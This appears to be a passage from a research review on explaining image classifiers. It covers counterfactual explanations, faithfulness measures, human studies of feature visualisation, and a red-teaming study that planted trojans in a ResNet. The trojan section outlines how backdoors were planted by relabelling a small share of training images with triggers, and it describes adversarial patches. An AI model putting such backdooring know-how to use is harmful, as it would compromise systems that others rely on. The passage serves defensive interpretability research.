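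Chowdhury and colleagues initially also trained the generator to keep each new image close to the original. The generator learned to leave the image looking the same and add imperceptible noise that changed the classifier's answer. The same kind of noise might let a generator satisfy the agent perception loss of Rupprecht and colleagues without drawing the ball. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the closeness requirement with one that keeps distances between images proportional to distances between their features.

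Even a perfectly realistic image can be an adversarial example. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output can fluctuate among realistic images in ways that do not reflect its general behaviour. Suppose that $z$ measures how broadly a person smiles, every value of $z$ gives a realistic photograph, and the classifier answers "smiling" whenever

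$$f(z) = z + 0.3 \sin(20z)$$

is positive. Broadly speaking, the score rises with the smile and the answer should change at $z = 0$. But a search for the smallest change from $z = 0.3$ stops at about 0.26, where a ripple briefly takes the score below zero. The two photographs look nearly the same. No generator can rule this out, because both of them are realistic.

Small changes to a generator's code can add up as they did with pixels, but the effect is weaker when the code has fewer dimensions. Aligned changes to the pixels had 84 times the effect of random ones. The same calculation gives 64 times for the 4,096 features in Nguyen and colleagues' generator and 10 times for a code of 100 numbers.

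Bender and colleagues try to ignore the ripples by smoothing the classifier. Averaging the score above over one full wave would leave only $z$, and the search would continue until the smile disappears. Averaging a real classifier this way would be too slow, so their method, SCE, trains a smoother copy and follows the copy's gradient. A diffusion model keeps the images realistic, and the search stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

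Whether to ignore the ripples depends on the purpose. They are a real property of the classifier, which would misclassify a photograph at $z = 0.26$. The smoothed version is more useful for learning what the classifier generally labels as "smiling", while the ripples might be more useful for finding errors.

### Testing a change on a second network

To detect ripples and hidden noise, the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues introduces a measure called the non-adversarial rate. They train a second network to imitate the first, starting from different random weights. Then they take the counterfactuals that changed the first network's answer and count how many also change the second network's:

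$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{both changed}}}{N_{\text{first changed}}}.$$

They compared SCE with three earlier methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. All four use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic.

| Classifier detects | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

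For smiles, most changes carried over to the second network, but for tumours, more than two thirds of ACE's changes did not, even though ACE uses a diffusion model. These rates count only the images for which a method changed the original classifier's answer, so SCE's 100% for tumours covers only 53% of the images.

The diffusion model is still useful. On simple synthetic images of a grey square, removing it from SCE lowered the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%. When the smoothing was removed instead, SCE could change the answer for only 2% of images, too few to show how smoothing affects the rate. SCE may also have an advantage over the other methods in this test, because it searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another.

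Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe an important weakness in the measure. Adversarial patterns often transfer between networks trained on the same data, and a pattern that fools both networks passes the test. In their comparison on blond hair, SCE had the highest non-adversarial rate, 96.5%, but it often achieved this by painting masks and textures over faces. Their new method, DiDAE, scored 82.7% with edits that looked much more like ordinary changes of hair colour or sex.

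They therefore give more weight to whether counterfactuals help repair a classifier when added to its training data. On that test, DiDAE removed 35.5% of the blond-hair classifier's error and SCE removed 23.4%, although the SCE figure comes from a single run. This test is harder to pass with meaningless patterns, but it measures usefulness for training, which is only indirectly related to faithfulness.

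The non-adversarial rate can also fail in the opposite direction, by penalising a correct explanation. Suppose the network under study has a flaw that its imitation does not share, such as responding to a faint mark on an empty road. A counterfactual that exposes this flaw would count as adversarial, even though it explains the network correctly. The rate is higher for counterfactuals that work on both networks, but sometimes an explanation is needed precisely because one network is unusual.

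### When the generator is also part of the test

Some measures of faithfulness themselves depend on a generator. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this in *GRAIL*, using signals such as heartbeats rather than images. Their method estimates how much each part of a signal contributes to a network's output by replacing that part with a realistic alternative produced by a generator.

The explanations were tested by removing parts of the signal again and checking whether the parts with the highest estimated importance changed the output most. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. On synthetic signals, GRAIL scored 0.87 when the generator filled in the removed parts, while all twelve competing methods scored below zero. With a simpler, less realistic replacement, GRAIL scored −0.18 and every competing method scored above zero.

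The ranking thus depended almost entirely on how the test removed evidence. On real heartbeats, the two tests' results differed less. In the test that used the generator, GRAIL led with 0.83 against 0.66 for the best competitor. In the other, it trailed with 0.37 against 0.52.

Menadjiev and colleagues warn that a more expressive generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the measure less meaningful. As their generators became more expressive, the replacements increasingly resembled those made by pasting in pieces of other signals. The realistic and unrealistic tests therefore became more alike, and a high score in the realistic test meant less.

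They also tested the generator directly by checking whether real values fell within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The largest gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 23 to 40 percentage points, depending on the data. The generator was badly calibrated even on the data where the explanations scored as most faithful, so a good explanation score is not evidence of a good generator. Images carry the same risk whenever one generator both produces the explanations and defines the test.

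### Real data or every possible input

Much of the disagreement about faithfulness comes from confusing what a network does on real data with the function it computes for every possible input.

The neurons with weights $(1.2, 0.4, 0.5)$ and $(1.2, 0.4, 50)$ behave identically on real data but compute different functions. A search through a perfect generator would return the same image for both, while a free search would return different images. Both results are correct, the first about the neurons' behaviour on real data and the second about the functions they compute. If a sensor fault set the third input to 0.1, the first neuron's score would rise by 0.05 and the second's by 5, a difference that only the free search would have revealed in advance.

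The measures above also test different things. The unfaithfulness score of Altmeyer and colleagues compares a counterfactual with inputs that the classifier scores highly, wherever those inputs lie. The non-adversarial rate relies on a second network trained to imitate the first on a particular set of images, so it provides little information about how the first behaves far from those images. An explanation could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other without contradiction.

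Using DiDAE, Bender and colleagues (2026) found that a view down a receding railway track pushed a classifier of railway carriages towards "freight car". The classifier gave this label even to generated images of a track with no carriage. This behaviour is a property of the function it learned, but on real test photographs with such tracks, the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong. Many of the generated images also changed the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so the tracks may not have been the only cause of the label.

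"Real data" can mean either the training data or the inputs a network receives in use. A generator trained on recorded frames covers only the training data. For the driving agent trained only around careful pedestrians, even a perfect generator of its training frames would have left out people who step into the road.

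## Tests with people and with planted faults

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still not help the person looking at it. Some researchers have therefore tested whether people can recognise what a synthesised image shows. Others have tested whether the image helps people predict the network's response to a new input or find a fault.

Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the others. Almost anyone would recognise a realistic picture of a lawn mower on grass, but the picture doesn't help them predict the neuron's response to a mower on a concrete floor. And someone who can predict how a classifier responds to ordinary photographs may not know that a green star stuck on a wallet makes the classifier label the wallet an orangutan.

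### Predicting which photograph a neuron prefers

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict what activates channels of GoogLeNet. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible, then decided which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The example images were either real photographs or images synthesised with the frequency-based method of Olah and colleagues.

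The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic examples and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels chosen for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than random ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

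The test favours photographs as explanations because the questions also use photographs. If all the examples show dogs and only one of the new photographs does, a participant can answer without knowing whether the channel responds to eyes or fur. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. This is reasonable, but the main argument for synthesis was that it can separate features that occur together in real photographs, and participants rarely need to separate them in this task.

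### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A follow-up study by much of the same team made the task depend more on such details. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each. A grey or coloured square covered the part that mattered most to the channel in one copy and the part that mattered least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

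Each condition had 50 participants, recruited online. They chose correctly 60% of the time without examples and 67% with synthetic ones. They also scored 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important part. Without examples, a simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible was right 63% of the time.

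Photographs no longer helped participants more than synthetic images did. Online recruitment does not explain this, because the team repeated the earlier task on the same platform and photographs again helped more. Synthetic images may be better at showing which part of a photograph matters, which would make up for being harder to interpret. Or the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Two of the researchers took the test and scored at most six points higher than the online participants, so there was little room for any kind of example to help.

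Neither study used a learned generator, so they don't show whether more realistic synthetic images would have helped people more. Both tested a 2017 visualisation method on a 2014 network, and newer methods produce clearer images.

### Realism from a frequency spectrum

Two of the newer methods are designed to produce realistic images without a learned generator. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) presented the first, MACO. Like the frequency-based method of Olah and colleagues, it builds the image from waves. Each wave has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall.

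The older method adjusts both. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, the fine waves in the resulting images were much stronger than in real photographs. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\,h\big(\theta,\; \tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. At each step, $\tau$ takes a random crop and adds a little noise. The method fixes the magnitudes rather than the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

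This constraint rules out static, because static's fine waves are as strong as its broad ones. But the constraint contains no information about objects, so with random phases the same magnitudes produce something like a picture of clouds. A mower or a patch of grass in a MACO image must therefore have come from the target network.

This makes MACO a useful check on a generator. If a generator puts grass under a mower and MACO does not, the grass may come from the generator rather than the network. If both show grass, the network probably responds to it.

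### Realism from reference images

The second method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), takes much more information from real images. It replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations inside the target network resemble those of about 50 reference images. For an output neuron, the references are random photographs of the class. For an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most.

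VITAL compares the activations after sorting them by size. If a channel has $P$ positions, its contribution to the loss is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(a_{(k)}(x) - \bar a_{(k)}\big)^2,$$

where $a_{(k)}(x)$ is the $k$-th largest activation for the generated image $x$, and $\bar a_{(k)}$ is the average of the $k$-th largest activations for the references.

Suppose a channel detects beaks at four positions, and its sorted activations for real birds are typically $(5, 1, 0, 0)$. An image with a beak at every position might give $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, for a loss of $(0 + 16 + 25 + 25)/4 = 16.5$. Activation maximisation would score this image higher than an image with one beak. The one-beak image has zero loss wherever the beak is, because sorting discards the positions. Losing the positions can also cause layout errors, and VITAL does poorly on complex scenes such as an ambulance.

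The references can also bring in things that the neuron ignores, such as the grass behind a bird. VITAL reduces this problem for inner neurons by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron, but it normally doesn't do this for whole classes. When Görgün and colleagues applied this weighting to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed little besides the cap. They acknowledge the trade-off, since the whole mushroom is easier to understand but the cap is closer to what the classifier uses.

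VITAL therefore avoids the biases of a learned generator but can introduce similar ones through its reference images, on which its visualisations depend heavily. Adding 20 images from other classes to the references reduced the share of class visualisations that CLIP recognised from 67% to 47%.

### Recognising the images

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. For a 50-layer ResNet, CLIP identified the class in 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also ran a three-part recognition test with 58 people.

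In the most informative part, participants described a class visualisation in their own words, without knowing the class. A language model measured how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion, an earlier method that also matches statistics of network features. In another part, participants rated how well an image matched a given class name, and VITAL again did best. This test is easier because participants know from the name what to look for.

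For inner neurons, participants rated how closely images from VITAL and MACO resembled the real image patches that activated each neuron most. VITAL's images scored clearly higher, but they had been made to match such patches, so the result shows that the matching worked without showing that people understood the neurons better.

The same caution applies to the class visualisations. A method that starts from photographs of tigers should produce something that looks like a tiger, so a recognisable tiger reveals little about how the classifier identifies tigers.

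VITAL's more realistic images still activated neurons strongly. The researchers compared the synthesised images for 90 inner neurons with the 50 real images that activated each neuron most. On average, a VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these real images 56% of the time, and a MACO image only 26% of the time. MACO's own tests showed a clearer trade-off between realism and activation, since removing its random crops and noise raised the output neuron's activation from about 5 to 12 but made the images less realistic.

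### Whether realism improves predictions

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the task in which squares cover different parts of a photograph. They analysed answers from 174 people about 19 classes and three networks. Some participants saw MACO images, others saw images made with Olah and colleagues' method, and a control group saw none.

People who saw MACO images without the transparency mask, which hides unimportant parts of the image, had about 2.5 times the control group's odds of answering correctly. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right 79% with them. With the mask, the odds were twice the control group's.

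The older method probably helps people a little. Fel and colleagues found no statistically significant increase with it, and conclude that it does not help people understand deeper networks. But their figures imply that it multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a score of 60% to 66%. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured almost the same gain, from 60% to 67%, and theirs was significant.

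The MACO study is good evidence that synthetic images have improved, but it had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether synthetic images are now as useful as photographs. It also tested only output neurons, for classes such as peacock and broccoli. A participant who recognised a peacock in the MACO image could choose the copy in which more of the peacock was visible, and the word "peacock" might have helped them just as much.

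Results on the task also depend on where the squares are placed. In a pilot study with 42 people, one square often covered only background, and participants without visualisations were right 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

A second study of VITAL, also with 42 people, followed the same general procedure and included nine inner neurons. Participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the method of Olah and colleagues. These percentages fit a total of 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. The study reports no scores for people who saw photographs or for people who saw no images. If the questions were as easy as those in the MACO pilot, the images may have contributed only a small part of the 95%.

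### Planting faults to see who finds them

Prediction studies mostly use ordinary photographs, but the most valuable explanation might reveal a failure that such photographs never trigger. This is hard to test with natural faults because nobody has a complete list of them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 faults called trojans in a 50-layer ResNet. A trojan makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears.

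The researchers planted four trojans of each type by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, about one in 3,000 for most trojans, and training the network further. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trojan | Example of a trigger | Resulting answer | Success rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 92–98% |
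| Style | The whole image redrawn with a jaguar's texture | Vizsla (a breed of dog) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in an ordinary photograph | Cicada | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which produce saliency maps. The test gave these tools a large advantage because the images already contained the trigger. In practice, someone who had such images might notice the fault without a saliency map. For the patch trojans, the researchers measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

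They then tested nine synthesis methods that did not have access to such images, seven from earlier research and two new. For each trojan, people saw ten synthesised images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people evaluated each method.

| Method | What the search changes | Uses a learned generator | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
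| TABOR | Pixels and a mask | No | Among the worst |
| Frequency-based, output neuron | Waves | No | Among the worst |
| Frequency-based, inner neurons | Waves | No | Among the worst |
| Drawing network, inner neurons | Weights of a small network | No | In between |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels of a pasted patch | No | In between |
| Drawing network, output neuron | Weights of a small network | No | Among the best |
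| RFLA-Perturb | Activations inside a generator | Yes | Among the best |
| RFLA-Gen (new) | Weights of a generator | Yes | Among the best |
| SNAFUE (new) | Starts with a generator, ends with photographs | At first | Among the best |

None of the methods helped people choose the correct trigger more than half the time overall, and none worked for the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine methods at once gave the best average result, though its lead may be due to chance.

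The comparison between the adversarial patch and RFLA-Perturb comes closest to a controlled test of the generator. Both methods search for a patch that produces the wrong answer when pasted into many images. The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels directly, with a penalty on total variation, while RFLA-Perturb adjusts a generator that draws the patch. RFLA-Perturb had the best average of the seven existing methods, which suggests that the generator helped.

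But a good result did not require a learned generator. The drawing network, which calculates a colour for each position in the image, starts with random weights and is not trained on photographs. It tends to produce smooth, coherent shapes, and for output neurons this was enough to put it in the leading group. Some of the benefit of a generator may therefore come from suppressing static rather than from what it has learned about real objects.

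The scores probably overstate how useful the images would be to an engineer, who would not have a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues also suspect that some people chose correctly by accident, because a meaningless pattern happened to look more like the trigger than like the other options. Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find.

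### Why realism can hide a trigger

A search that favours realistic images has difficulty finding a planted trigger, because the fault links things that are unrelated in ordinary photographs, such as forks and cicadas. Suppose a picture of a cicada and a picture of a fork each raise the "cicada" score by 10, while a pattern of static raises it by 20. Without a penalty for unrealistic images, the search returns the static. Now suppose the penalty is 15 for the static, 5 for the fork and 2 for the cicada, because the generator was trained to make realistic pictures of cicadas. The search then returns the cicada, which is realistic and activates the neuron but reveals nothing about the fault.

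A stronger preference for realism makes this worse if the trigger is something the generator rarely or never produces. Fel and colleagues similarly note that MACO's fixed magnitudes may rule out images that would reveal a spurious feature. Style trojans are particularly difficult for the patch methods because the trigger is a texture across the whole image, so no single object would reveal it.

SNAFUE tries to avoid the problem by using realistic images only at the end. It first uses a generator to make patches that fool the network, without requiring them to look natural. It then searches a large collection of real images for ones that produce similar activations, discards any the network already associates with the target class, and keeps those that fool the network most often.

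This search can fail even when the candidate images include the answer. Casper and colleagues added the triggers of the four patch trojans to the candidates, and SNAFUE ranked only two of the four triggers among its top ten. Discarding images of the target class does not always work either. When SNAFUE searched for ways to make a hippopotamus look like an Indian elephant, it returned pictures of African elephants.

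SNAFUE also found faults nobody had planted. In an ordinary 18-layer ResNet, pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope made the network more likely to answer "carton", and pasting pictures of young children onto a tandem bicycle made it answer "tricycle". The researchers searched for such errors between 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses. Of the 5,000 best patches, 963 caused the error at least half the time. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and vehicles, only one patch in 1,000 was that reliable.

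The final patches are real images, so these errors cannot be artefacts of the generator, but their causes can still be unclear. For one pair of dog breeds, the successful patches shared brown fur, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and looking at them did not reveal which of these had changed the network's answer.
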